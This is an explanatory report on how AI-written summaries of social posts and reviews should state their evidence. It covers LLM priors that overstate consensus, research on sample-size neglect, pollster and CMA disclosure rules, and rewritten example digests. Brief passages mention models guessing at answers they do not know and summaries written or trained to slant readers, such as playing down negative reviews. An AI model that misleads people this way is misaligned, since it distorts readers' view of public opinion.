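A guessing rate of 59 percent doesn't mean that 59 percent of a model's answers are false, because the rate covers only the questions the model didn't get right. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the benchmark, answers 79 percent of the questions correctly at maximum effort and has a net score (correct minus incorrect) of 67. That implies it answers about 12 percent of the questions incorrectly, which is roughly 57 percent of the 21 percent it didn't get right. A very knowledgeable model can guess at most of what it doesn't know and still be wrong on only about one question in eight.

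These habits can change quickly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm changed its question set in October, so the 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra is not evidence that the rate rose again.

The rates give only weak support for building a company's digests on a Gemini model. The benchmark asks factual questions, each with one right answer that the model either learned in training or did not. A summarizer has its evidence in front of it, but what the silent passengers think is not in any training data. It can also narrow its claim from "passengers" to "nine of the 12 posts read" instead of choosing between answering and declining, and the benchmark doesn't test that skill. A model that rarely guesses at facts might also be more careful when describing public opinion, but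 somebody would have to check.

### When the posts run out

If asked how passengers feel about a new timetable, a language model will produce a plausible answer even without any posts to summarize, because its training text contains many complaints from commuters. What a model would say about a group without evidence acts as a prior, in the sense used earlier for Bayesian estimates. The fewer posts the model is given, the more this prior can shape the summary.

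Suppose a model's prior is worth 20 posts, 18 of them angry. If it then receives two calm posts, its expected angry share is 18 out of 22, or 82 percent. A digest using that estimate under the heading "what passengers are saying" would report widespread anger when neither passenger was angry. If the model received 12 posts instead, three of them angry, the estimate would still be 66 percent.

Language models don't literally add up posts this way, and using a prior isn't a mistake in itself. An analyst who draws on earlier timetable changes can name that source and say how much weight it carries. But when a model blends its prior with two posts, the result looks like a summary of the posts alone.

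Researchers have partly measured how good such priors are by using models in place of survey respondents. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) described 395 groups of Americans, defined by sex, race, education and religion, to GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. They had the models answer questions on abortion and unauthorized immigration from a large 2020 election survey. They then used the token probabilities to calculate each model's predicted split of answers within each group, and compared this with the real answers.

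The largest models made groups look far more united than they were. On abortion, 40 percent of the groups in the survey were nearly unanimous, meaning that over 95 percent of members gave the same answer. For GPT-4 and the largest Llama, 80 percent were. On immigration, 30 percent of groups were nearly unanimous in the survey, compared with close to 100 percent for every model except the smallest Llama.

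The survey's own figure on abortion is probably too high, which makes two Llama models look more accurate than they are, at 40 percent for the middle size and 30 for the smallest. The survey's 6,475 respondents average about 16 per group, and many groups must be much smaller. Its 46 Muslims, for example, are spread over as many as 60 combinations of sex, race and education. A group with one respondent is always unanimous, so real groups are likely to be more divided than the survey suggests, and the larger models' exaggeration is worse than the published gap.

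The models' answers also depended on how much detail the description contained. When it gave only sex, race and education, GPT-4 and the largest Llama mostly chose the option that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion, as about half of the survey's respondents did. Adding religion changed their most common answer to allowing abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. The models' answers for subgroups therefore did not add up to their answers for the whole population, as they would in a real survey. A digest might likewise report different opinions for the same people depending on whether its instructions call them "passengers" or "season-ticket holders".

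Li and colleagues suggest that models exaggerate agreement because training rewards correct predictions. If 60 percent of a group holds a view, always answering with that view matches a random member 60 percent of the time, while answering in proportion matches only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). This explanation fits the later training that turns a model into a chatbot better than it fits basic language-model training. Basic training bases its penalty on the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, not on matches, and that penalty is lowest on average when the probabilities equal the true proportions. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap* also attributes the shift in stated confidence toward certainty to the later training.

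In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5. They gave the models the demographic profiles of 978 survey respondents and compared the predicted answers to 20 climate questions with the real ones. The predicted answers varied 27.9 percent less than the real ones. The models overestimated concern about climate change in groups that had little and underestimated it in groups that were very concerned.

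Lower variance alone doesn't show that the models are flawed. Predictions based only on age, race and income should vary less than real people's opinions, because those traits explain only part of what people think. Other errors are harder to excuse. The models predicted that women would be more concerned than men among White, Hispanic and Black Americans. This was true of White and Hispanic Americans, but Black women in the survey were slightly less concerned than Black men. The models had wrongly applied the majority's pattern to Black Americans.

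*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), by contrast, found that models, especially Claude, did well at predicting how far people misjudge their fellow citizens' support. The models received varying amounts of information about each country, and the paper compared their predictions with a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Priors can evidently be good for national averages even when they are poor for the spread of opinion within a small group.

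### From simulated respondents to summaries

No experiment described here gave a model a few posts and measured how much its prior influenced the summary. That influence is inferred from the fact that the same kinds of model used in the experiments also write summaries, with the same associations from training. If the inference is right, summaries of only a few posts would tend to overstate consensus and lean toward the opinion a group is best known for.

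The inference has weak points. Posts about a canceled bus give a model specific text to work from, while the simulated respondents were described only by demographic labels. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) warned in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that multiple-choice surveys differ from the open-ended writing people use models for. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are also several generations behind the models of late 2026. The effect is probably small when a system summarizes hundreds of clear posts and largest when it has two or three short or sarcastic ones.

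The danger remains even when the total is large, because summaries often break a public into groups. Kim and colleagues report that at least seven US federal agencies were using AI tools to analyze public comments in 2024, including an Interior Department system that processes millions of comments on environmental reviews. A prior has little influence on a summary of millions of comments. But if an official asks the same system what ranchers in one county think, and only four of them commented, the answer may depend more on what the model's training text contains about ranchers than on those four comments.

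## How readers respond to counts, percentages and caveats

A company could add the sample size to its digest, so that it reads "Passengers are furious (based on 12 posts)." This would help if it made readers less sure that most passengers are angry. It would have no effect if they skipped the number, and it would do harm if they took it as a sign that someone had measured the anger properly.

For more than 50 years, psychologists have studied how people use sample size, mostly with questions about babies, playing cards and product ratings. The main experiments on AI summaries are recent, and they tested the effects of features other than sample size, such as a summary's format or the side it takes, so the evidence on disclosing sample size comes mainly from the older work.

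### Neglect of sample size

In *Subjective Probability*, Kahneman and Tversky (1972) asked people to imagine two large decks of cards, one with five-sixths of its cards marked X and the rest marked O, and the other with the proportions reversed. Someone picks a deck at random and draws a few cards, most of them Xs. People were asked how likely it was that these cards came from the deck with more Xs.

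Different groups saw samples of four Xs and two Os, eight and four, or 40 and 20. The median answer was about 70 percent for all three samples, close to the two-thirds share of Xs in each. The correct answer is 96 percent for the six-card sample and practically 100 percent for the 60-card sample.

People found five Xs and one O more convincing than 40 Xs and 20 Os, although the larger sample is much stronger evidence. If readers treat posts the same way, five angry posts out of six will persuade them more than 40 out of 60. Even if the posts were sampled at random, the Wilson interval for five out of six would run from 44 to 97 percent, so fewer than half of all posts might be angry. For 40 out of 60, it would run from 54 to 77 percent.

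People were too cautious about every sample in the card problem, but in another problem they overlooked how much a small sample can vary. A town has two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15. Over a year, the smaller hospital has more days when over 60 percent of the babies are boys, about 55 compared with 25, because its percentage of boys varies more from day to day. When 50 Stanford undergraduates were asked which hospital would have more such days in this version of the problem, 10 chose the smaller, 12 chose the larger and 28 said the two would be about the same.

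Training only partly corrects people's misjudgments about small samples. Kahneman and Tversky asked psychologists at professional meetings to suppose that an experiment with 20 subjects had produced a statistically significant result, then to estimate how likely another 10 subjects were to produce a significant result on their own. The median answer was 85 percent, while a realistic answer is slightly under 50 percent.

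Kahneman and Tversky remark that people often take a percentage seriously even when it rests on a "ridiculously small" number of observations. They also think people could learn the correct rule fairly easily, but don't follow it when left to themselves.

### When people do use sample size

Other researchers found that people did pay attention to sample size. In *Intuitions About Sample Size*, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1997) tried to explain the conflicting results. They collected 35 studies in which people had to choose between a larger sample, a smaller sample and no difference. In 29 of them, the question was about many repeated samples, as in the hospital problem. The median share of correct answers was 33 percent, the same as for random guessing.

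The other six studies asked about a single sample of each size, for example which hospital is more likely to have over 60 percent boys on one particular day. Their median was 76 percent. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer conclude that people generally understand that a larger sample is a better guide to the population, but that this intuition doesn't help them judge how much repeated samples vary.

Six studies is a small number, and the researchers also cite an experiment that found no difference between the two kinds of question. The answer options matter too. The share of correct answers rose by more than 30 percentage points when people couldn't answer "no difference".

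If the explanation is right, most readers who see two digests about the timetable, one based on 12 posts and the other on 1,200, will know that the second is more reliable. Interpreting changes in a weekly digest is harder. If the angry posts go from 6 of 12 one week to 9 of 12 the next, a reader has to know how much samples of 12 vary by chance to tell whether opinion has changed, and people did badly on that kind of question.

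Readers also rarely see two digests side by side. In the card problem, each group saw only one sample, and its size had no visible effect on the answers, even though the question was about a single draw. Someone who reads "based on 12 posts" under a single summary likewise has no other number to compare it with.

### Review counts as a sign of popularity

Shoppers may not use review counts to judge how precise a rating is. In *The Love of Large Numbers* (2017), Powell, Yu and colleagues showed participants pairs of invented products, such as phone cases, with an average rating and number of reviews for each, and asked which product they preferred.

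*The Love of Large Numbers Revisited*, by Heck, Seiling and Bröder, illustrates the problem with two phone cases. One averages 3.1 stars from 150 reviews, and the other averages 3.4 stars from 25. Phone cases in general average about 3.7. The second case has the higher rating, and its below-average score is more likely to be bad luck because it comes from fewer reviews.

If a shopper gives the general average the weight of 50 reviews, the best estimate is 3.25 stars for the first case and 3.6 for the second, so the gap grows from 0.30 to 0.35 stars. More reviews make a poor rating more believable, which is a reason to avoid the product.

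Participants in the 2017 experiments generally preferred the product with more reviews, often even when its rating was lower. Heck and colleagues found the same preference among 244 participants, using a wider range of ratings. People decided faster and more confidently when the product with more reviews also had the higher rating.

People probably took the number of reviews as a sign of popularity. This can be sensible, and Heck and colleagues point out that "bias" may be the wrong word when other buyers know more than the shopper does. But the shopper can already see what those buyers thought of the phone case. If 150 of them gave it a poor rating on average, their purchases are a weak recommendation.

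These experiments come closest to testing the effect of disclosing n, because the researchers varied the review count that people saw. They suggest that "based on 4,300 reviews" could make a product more attractive even when the summary below it is unfavorable. In the timetable digest, a large count might instead make the complaint seem more important. Both are extrapolations, because participants saw star ratings, which are simpler than a paragraph, and always had two products to compare.

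Even readers who correctly treat the count as a measure of precision can misjudge public sentiment, because the count doesn't show how much the people who posted differ from everyone else.

### One voice heard several times

Repetition can make an opinion seem popular even when people know that only one person is repeating it. *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) showed this in six experiments. Scientific American's *Everyone Agrees* describes a design in which volunteers read opinions from an invented focus group and then judged how common each opinion was. One member repeating an opinion influenced these judgments almost as much as several members expressing it, according to Science Update's *Opinion Repetition* (2007).

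Weaver and colleagues trace the effect to memory. People easily recall an opinion they have met several times, and they take that ease as a sign that many others hold it. They don't seem to consciously treat repetition as evidence about the group, which may be why they made this mistake even when they knew there was only one speaker.

The effect was strongest among people who knew nothing beforehand about the group's preferences, according to Science Update. A reader in another city who knows a bus company only from the digest would probably be easier to mislead than a daily passenger who has heard others talk about the timetable.

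Suppose the 12 timetable posts came from four accounts. A note giving the number of accounts would correct the count, but a reader who had already scrolled past the same complaint nine times might still feel it was widespread. Stating the complaint once in a summary could reduce this effect. A product page could recreate it by repeating a complaint in a summary paragraph, a row of features and review snippets, all drawn from the same few reviews. The experiments didn't include such pages.

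People make a similar mistake with factual reports. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil gave participants several reports that reached the same conclusion, based either on independent primary sources or on a single shared one. Participants were equally confident in the conclusion either way, even immediately after stating that agreement among independent sources is more believable.

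In *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*, Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) found a limit to this illusion, in which people give a claim repeated from one source as much weight as a claim backed by several independent sources. They argued that people may doubt that the sources are really independent, which would make treating the two cases alike less of a mistake. When the researchers made the independence clear, participants did give more weight to the true consensus. The experiments didn't involve AI summaries, but they suggest that if a digest reports that the 7:15 bus never came, telling readers that all 50 posts repeat one passenger's account would be more useful than giving the number of posts.

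### Percentages and prose in comment threads

Reddit Reviews gives readers a written summary and a chart of positive, negative and mixed comments. Research on discussion threads suggests that these formats can influence people in opposite directions. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) had 144 participants read simulated online discussions of political topics. One type of AI summary gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, while the other described the main lines of the discussion in prose.

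According to a review of the paper, CHI 2026 map's *Narratives and Perspectives* (2026), the researchers used GPT-4.5 to generate six Reddit-style threads. Commenters in each thread argued strongly for one side, in either a civil or a toxic tone. The participants were from the United States and had a fixed amount of time to read.

Participants conformed more to the majority when they saw the percentages than when they read the comments alone. The prose summaries made polarized threads seem more balanced than they were, and participants changed their opinions less.

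An AI system could cause either effect without a factual error. The percentages may be right, and a prose summary may describe every argument correctly while giving the minority as much space as the majority. In the timetable digest, "75 percent of posts were angry" would give readers the split but might sway them toward the posters' opinion. "Some passengers miss the early bus, while others like the later ones" would probably sway them less, but it would hide that angry posts outnumbered the rest three to one.

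The prose summaries misled readers about the commenters, which happened to protect readers' own opinions on the issue from the majority's influence. A company could prevent conformity by making every discussion look evenly split, but it would be misinforming its readers.

Following the majority can be reasonable. A shopper who knows nothing about toasters may sensibly go along with the opinion of 90 percent of buyers. Readers have less reason to follow the majority in a political thread or in 12 posts about a timetable, where it may only be the side that was more eager to post. An accurate percentage of the comments can then move readers toward an opinion that most of the public rejects.

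Govers and colleagues compared formats, so their experiment does not show whether "75 percent of 12 comments" would influence people less than "75 percent". The card problem gives some reason to doubt that it would, because people answered that problem according to the proportion and ignored the number. It is also uncertain how large the effects would be on a real platform. Reddit users choose their own threads, recognize other users and see many discussions over time, and participants in the experiment did none of these things.

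### How summaries move attitudes and comments

A summary can influence readers even when the material behind it is on the same page. This matters because companies often link to the original reviews or posts so that readers can check a summary. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Of the 12 results on each page, four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral.

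Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written it from the same results, with instructions to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms. All of the information in the summary also appeared elsewhere on the page.

People who saw a favorable summary rated the topic 0.38 points higher on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary, and those who saw an unfavorable one rated it 0.40 points lower. Each shift was small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the typical participant spent less than five minutes on the whole study.

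Unfavorable summaries also lowered intentions to use the products and support for related policies, by about a third of a point each. Favorable summaries had no clear effect on either, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. Unfavorable summaries changed attitudes more when they appeared at the top of the page than in the middle. Favorable summaries had more influence on people who were less familiar with the topic and on those who generally trusted AI.

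Xu and colleagues suggest that people used the summary as a shortcut. Repetition may also have contributed, because readers encountered one side's points in both the summary and the results below it, much as people in the focus-group experiments encountered one member's opinion several times. The result is a reason not to rely on links alone, although participants couldn't click on anything and hadn't chosen what to search for. Xu and colleagues varied whether the summary appeared, where it appeared and which side it took, but not what readers learned about how many results it was based on.

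Summaries can also influence what people write. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on simulated social media where participants could join the conversation. The summaries improved comment quality without systematically increasing toxicity or negative emotion. But people engaged less with the threads, and their comments became closer in meaning to the AI summary.

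By contrast, CHI 2026 map found that neither percentage summaries nor prose summaries significantly changed people's willingness to engage, whereas the tone of the thread did. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since people's willingness to join a discussion can differ from how much they then take part.

The drift toward the summary could make later sample sizes misleading. Suppose a digest reports anger about the early bus, and 100 passengers who read it then post about the early bus. The next digest would have a much larger sample, but those posts would be less independent than readers might assume, because some passengers might have complained about something else if they hadn't seen the first digest. On Weibo, however, researchers found that the summaries had no effect on the sentiment of later posts. Heseltine and colleagues measured the effects of the summaries themselves,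 so their results don't show whether disclosing the number of comments would weaken the drift.

### Caveats and trust

A company might worry that readers will stop trusting its digests if it admits that one is based on 12 posts. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) studied a similar worry about official figures in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in all, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on topics such as global warming and immigration, with or without a numerical range or verbal caveat to express uncertainty.

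People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the caveat was put into words. This suggests that a company could give a range without losing much trust. But nine angry posts out of 12 give a range of 47 to 91 percent, and readers may react differently to a range that wide than to the narrow one around an official statistic.

Some loss of trust would be appropriate, because readers should trust a digest of 12 posts less than a well-run survey of 1,200 passengers. A caveat is useful if it lowers trust when the evidence is weak but not when it is strong, and average trust across all digests doesn't measure that difference.

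In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, participants had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

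Steyvers and colleagues also found that readers adjust their confidence to phrases such as "I am not sure". In both experiments, the AI system expressed doubt about questions with known answers. In a digest, "I'm not sure how passengers feel" would warn readers without telling them why the system was unsure. They couldn't tell whether it had read only 12 posts, in which case passengers might turn out to be nearly unanimous, or 12,000 conflicting posts, in which case passengers are probably divided.

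The FTC's research on weight-loss advertisements is more encouraging about numbers, since stating the average user's result almost eliminated the impression that dramatic losses were typical. But participants could learn directly from that number what a typical user could expect. Readers who see "Based on 12 posts" aren't given the typical passenger's opinion, and have to work out for themselves how little 12 posts can show about 200,000 people.

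### A direct test of disclosing the sample size

Researchers could test how disclosing the sample size affects readers by randomly giving each participant one version of the timetable digest. The first version would read "Passengers are furious". The second would add "based on 12 posts" and the third "based on 1,200 posts". A fourth would read "Nine of the 12 posts read were angry". Participants would estimate the share of all passengers who are angry, say how sure they are, and give their own opinion of the timetable. Nobody should see two versions, because comparing them would draw attention to the sample size in a way real digests seldom do.

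If participants use the number, those who read "12 posts" should be less sure of their estimates than those who read "1,200 posts". If all the versions with "Passengers are furious" produce the same answers, the number has no effect and the company would need to change that sentence. The question about participants' own opinions would show whether the count also makes them conform.

A fifth version could add "from people who chose to post" to the 1,200. If the large count makes readers too confident about passengers in general, this version would show whether a short explanation of self-selection corrects the error. The experiment would need many participants because the effects may be small. Xu and colleagues calculated that they needed 400 people per condition to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, so five versions of the digest would require about 2,000.

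## What a summary should say about its evidence

A company that publishes a digest this week can't wait for such an experiment, but it can use rules that pollsters, editors and the UK's consumer regulator already have for reporting what groups of people think. Several of those rules fit a summary of 12 posts.

### Pollsters' disclosure rules

AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, amended its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* in June 2026. The current version lists 12 kinds of information that researchers must publish with their results. It defines public opinion research as any systematic collection and analysis of people's attitudes, and its examples of populations include blog postings and a politician's social media feed. A digest of timetable posts fits that definition, although only AAPOR's members pledge to follow the code.

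Researchers who analyze posts must name the platform, the dates of the posts and the rules for including or excluding them. If they analyzed every post in the population, they must say so. They must also disclose any screening for bots, what they used AI for, and how people checked its output. AAPOR's *Call for Comments*, which explained the proposed changes, says researchers should state what they did and didn't do, so that readers "do not have to infer missing information".

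Under AAPOR's code, a report on a survey whose sample wasn't drawn at random may give a measure of precision only if it defines the measure, describes the statistical model behind it and explains how the researchers validated the model's assumptions. Otherwise, it must say that the sample wasn't random, that the report gives no measure of precision, and how this may affect the conclusions. AAPOR wrote this rule for surveys, but the reasoning applies equally to posts. A digest that gave the Wilson interval for its 12 posts as the range for all passengers would be treating people who chose to post as a random sample.

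Claims about a wider population must be "warranted by the sampling frames and other methods employed". The easiest way to comply is to limit the claim to a smaller population. A system that reads all 300 posts can report, without a margin of error, that 225 of them were angry, as long as it doesn't generalize to passengers.

### Editors' rules

The Associated Press stylebook, which many US newsrooms follow, has a chapter on polls. The 2018 version, reproduced in *For Newsrooms* (2018), tells reporters not to publish results for subgroups of fewer than 100 people. It also warns that a very large sample "may be an indicator of an unscientific and unreliable survey", because polls with several thousand respondents often come from mass text messages or website widgets. By these standards, 12 posts are too few for a percentage, and a summary of 40,000 posts needs more scrutiny because of its size.

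In its rules for covering a referendum, the BBC ruled out online votes and said it would not publish the number of contributions as a measure of support for either side, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory. Listeners could still hear what contributors thought.

Street interviews show viewers one person at a time, and nobody adds up the answers. They mislead when a presenter introduces three of them with "the public is angry". An AI digest often repeats the presenter's claim without mentioning the three interviews.

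Editors also need to be careful with the word "representative". The European Survey Research Association complains that pollsters use it to defend poor-quality polls. The UK's Market Research Society and the press regulator Impress tie the word to "a clearly defined audience" in their guidance. In a digest, "representative comments" may mean comments typical of the posts it used, while readers take them to be typical of passengers.

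### The UK rule on review summaries

In the UK, misleading summaries of reviews can be illegal. Since April 2025, the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* has banned publishing consumer reviews, or any information "derived from, or … influenced by" them, in a misleading way. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces the ban and can fine a business up to 10 percent of its global turnover. The CMA's guidance, *Fake reviews* (2025), treats "overall summaries" and "review counts" as information of this kind.

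The guidance mentions AI-generated review summaries once, where it requires publishers who find fake reviews to remove them and correct any summaries they affected. This matters because fake reviews may influence a summary out of proportion to their number, as Zhai and Ching argued about Amazon.

The guidance doesn't require a summary to state how many reviews the system read. A shop could print "4,300 ratings" above a paragraph that its system wrote from 60 reviews. Both might be accurate, but many shoppers would assume that the paragraph covered all 4,300. The act's list of misleading practices is not exhaustive, so the CMA could object, but it hasn't said whether it would.

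It is also unclear whether the ban covers a summary that generalizes beyond its sample. The guidance warns against highlighting positive reviews that don't reflect the experience of "reviewers overall". That standard compares the highlighted reviews with the other reviews, not with the opinions of buyers who didn't write one. If most reviewers dislike a kettle, a summary that says "most reviewers love it" clearly risks breaking the ban. "Buyers love it" is harder to judge when the reviewers do love it but nobody knows what the other buyers think.

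The act defines a consumer review as a review of a product, a trader or anything else relevant to a consumer's decision about a transaction. That probably includes a passenger's post about a bus service but not a post about an election. Trending-topic summaries may therefore fall largely outside the ban.

In *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* (2026), the law firm TLT reads the ban as covering AI summaries from models trained to play down negative reviews. That reading is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether a balanced summary must give its sample size.

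In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the CMA says that a service that uses AI to find cheap deals should prominently disclose "how much of the market has been looked at", what data it searched and any limitations in the results. By the same reasoning, a service that summarizes reviews should arguably disclose how many it read, though the CMA has not drawn that comparison itself. In a statement on the UK launch of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, the CMA (2026) repeated that what businesses tell consumers about a product must not "omit key information".

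Enforcement has not settled the question either. In July 2025, the CMA finished checking the websites of more than 100 businesses and found that 54 could be failing to comply, according to its *Online consumer reviews*. The check covered published policies on fake and paid-for reviews, not summaries.

In March 2026, the CMA opened five investigations, described in its *Fake and misleading reviews*. The most relevant one concerns the car sales site Autotrader and Feefo, which moderated its reviews. The CMA is investigating whether some one-star reviews never appeared on the site or counted toward its star ratings. None of the five cases is about an AI summary, and the CMA had reached no conclusions when it announced them. The investigations were still under way in October, when Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, promised an update "in the coming months".

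### Six facts about the evidence

The pollsters' list is too long for a digest, but six facts matter most for posts. Suppose the 300 timetable posts appeared on one social network between March 2 and 8, and the system read the 12 with the most likes.

| What to state | In the timetable case | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| How many reactions the system read | 12 posts | Taking a few voices for a crowd |
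| How many it found | 300 posts | Assuming that the system read everything |
| How many people wrote them | 12 people, one post each | Counting a busy poster several times |
| Where and when they appeared | One network, March 2 to 8 | Treating one site's mood last week as everyone's mood now |
| How the system chose them | The 12 with the most likes | Taking popular posts for typical ones |
| Whom they can speak for | The 12 people who wrote them | Extending the result to 200,000 passengers |

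Whose views a summary can describe depends on how the posts were chosen. The 12 most-liked posts are evidence only of their own authors' views, because the other 288 may be quite different. Twelve posts drawn at random from the 300 would support a rough estimate for all 300. To estimate the share of angry passengers, the company would need to draw passengers at random and get answers from them.

A summary shouldn't use the number of passengers as the denominator. A company that wanted to play down the anger could write "only nine of our 200,000 passengers complained". That would be misleading because the system didn't read the other 288 posts, and we can't tell whether passengers who posted nothing are satisfied or angry.

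The account of how the system chose posts should include what it removed, for example with a profanity filter like Apple's.

The count of nine angry posts is also a judgment, because a model classified the posts and may have misread a joke. An employee can check 12 posts in a few minutes. For 12,000 posts, the company could have someone label a random 200 and publish how often those labels matched the model's.

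### What belongs in the sentence and what behind a link

A fact about the evidence belongs in the summary itself if readers would draw a different conclusion without it. Details that mainly help readers check the work can go behind a link.

Both AAPOR and the CMA are wary of relying on links. AAPOR asks researchers to make the required facts available "without requiring the reader to navigate multiple sources or links". The CMA gives the example of a reviewer who disclosed a free product only behind a "learn more" link, which it treats as concealment. Hiding a free product is worse than hiding a sample size, but in both cases the people who most need the information are the least likely to tap the link.

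In the timetable digest, the sentence should therefore include the numbers nine and 12 and the word "posts". The total number of posts found, the platform, the dates and the selection method can go on the line below. The filtering rules, the checks on the model and the posts themselves can go behind a single link. By this standard, at least some of the counts that Amazon shows only after a tap belong in its main paragraph.

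Sometimes a fact from the second line has to move up. If one passenger had written all nine angry posts, "nine of the 12 posts were angry" would be true but misleading, so the sentence should say that one passenger wrote nine angry posts. If the company had deleted critical comments from its own page, a summary of the remaining comments should say so at the start.

### The timetable digest, rewritten

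A phone notification has room for one sentence:

> Nine of the 12 posts we read about the new timetable were angry.

A paragraph in the company's app can include the reason for the anger and the main limits of the evidence. This version fits within the 300 characters that Apple allows for an App Store summary:

> Nine of the 12 posts we read about the new timetable were angry, and six of those mentioned the canceled early bus. These were the 12 most-liked of 300 posts on one social network from March 2 to 8, so they don't show how passengers in general feel.

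The page behind the link can give the full account:

> We found 300 posts about the new timetable on one social network between March 2 and 8, each by a different person. Our AI system read only the 12 with the most likes. It labeled nine as angry, two as pleased and one as neutral. Six of the angry posts mentioned the canceled early bus, two mentioned the tiny print on the timetable, and one gave no reason. An employee read all 12 posts and agreed with the labels. We removed no posts for spam or bad language. People who post may feel differently from other passengers, and popular posts may differ from the rest, so we can't estimate how many passengers are angry. The 12 posts are below.

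A voice assistant has no second line and no link, and a listener can't glance back at a number:

> I read twelve posts about the new timetable. Nine were angry, mostly about losing the early bus. All twelve came from people who chose to post, so I can't tell how most passengers feel.

The spoken version starts with the number of posts so that a listener who interrupts after the first few words still hears how small the sample is. It leaves out the dates and likes, but the assistant should be able to give them if the listener asks how it picked the posts.

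### Why "nine of the 12 posts we read" is safer than "75% of passengers"

"Nine of the 12 posts we read were angry" is false only if the system misread or miscounted the posts, and anyone who has them can check. "75% of passengers are angry" means that 150,000 of the 200,000 passengers are angry. The posts support that figure only if the people who posted feel much like those who didn't, which the posts themselves can't show.

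A summary should state both how many items it covers and what they are. "75% of posts were angry" could describe three posts out of four or 9,000 out of 12,000. "Nine of 12 passengers are angry" gives the numbers, but it sounds as if the company had questioned 12 passengers, when the evidence was 12 posts.

The percentage also looks more precise than the evidence allows, because each of the 12 posts accounts for about eight points. If one of the nine angry posts turns out to be a joke, 75 percent becomes 67 percent. Changing "nine of the 12" to "eight of the 12" shows that the difference is a single post.

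Counts become clumsy when samples are large. "About three-quarters of the 11,900 posts we read" is easier to take in than "8,914 of the 11,885 posts we read" and still gives the scale. A company could use counts below 100 reactions and percentages above that, borrowing the Associated Press's minimum for subgroups. The threshold is a convention, since statistical reliability doesn't change abruptly at 100.

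The safer sentence is less useful to a manager deciding whether to bring back the early bus, because it describes only posts and the manager needs to know about passengers. But "75% of passengers" would make the manager think the company already had the answer, when it still needs to run a survey.

### Three objections to stating the numbers

The BBC's referendum rule suggests an objection to publishing counts at all. Readers may treat "9,000 of 12,000 posts" as a poll result because it looks like a measurement, even though the posters selected themselves. Counts may also draw readers toward the majority, as in Govers and colleagues' experiment, and they give campaigners a reason to flood a platform with posts.

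Leaving out the number solves this problem only if the summary also leaves out any claim about quantity. A broadcaster that withheld its tally but reported that "voters are furious" would still tell its audience which side was ahead, and would make it harder for them to see how weak the evidence was. For elections and referendums, the objection is strong enough that a summary should describe the arguments without giving a tally or saying "most". The objection is weaker for a topic like a bus timetable, because campaigners have less reason to target it and few readers will mistake nine posts out of 12 for a poll.

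Large counts are more misleading, so a digest that gives one should say in the same sentence that the posters chose to speak. Adding a figure from a more representative sample would help more. AAPOR's *Journalist guide to understanding polls surveys* recommends comparing a poll with others on the same topic, and a company that has surveyed a random sample of passengers could print that result next to the posts. Stating the average user's result had a similar corrective effect in the FTC's weight-loss advertisements.

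A summary can state its sample size in a short sentence, though designers may object that caveats make summaries unreadable. "Nine of the 12 posts we read were angry." has 40 characters, compared with 23 for "Passengers are furious." The longer sentence also tells readers more, because the count is part of the finding rather than a caveat.

The objection is right about standard warnings. A notice that AI can make mistakes appears under strong and weak summaries alike, so it doesn't help readers tell them apart, and readers soon stop noticing it. The objection is also right about summaries with many topics, since separate counts for a backpack's straps, zippers, pockets and color would make a paragraph tiring to read. The writer can state the total once at the top and add a separate count only where it might change a shopper's decision. If 900 buyers complained about the straps, that number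 belongs in the paragraph, but the count for the color can stay behind the link.

Many readers already know that comments aren't polls, as Haigh and colleagues' findings on "scientists say" suggest. But they can't know whether the system read 12 posts or 12,000, or that it chose the most popular ones, unless the summary includes this information.

Professionals also make this mistake. ESRA addresses its statement mainly to journalists because the media increasingly cover online opinion polls without enough scrutiny of their methods. If reporters can mistake volunteers for the public, some passengers probably will too, especially when a notification or another website repeats the sentence without its heading. Readers who already know the difference only have to read 17 more characters.

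### Declining to generalize

When a system finds too few posts to support a general statement, it can say so, as in "We found only two posts about the new timetable, too few to summarize." This is more informative than leaving the space blank, which readers might take to mean that the system hadn't searched or that nobody had complained.

A summary can also report a single reaction as such: "One passenger wrote that without the early bus she gets to work 40 minutes late." This shows how the change can affect someone without implying how many others are in her position. It is often the best way to report a rare but serious problem, such as a heater that caught fire or a bus stop where a wheelchair user can't board. It also suits political topics, where a tally would invite manipulation.

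Readers may take a quoted passenger to be typical, as many participants did with the customers in the FTC's testimonials. Three angry quotations in a row would suggest widespread anger. The company can reduce this risk by setting in advance a rule for choosing quotations, such as quoting one post for each main opinion, and by saying how many posts expressed each opinion.

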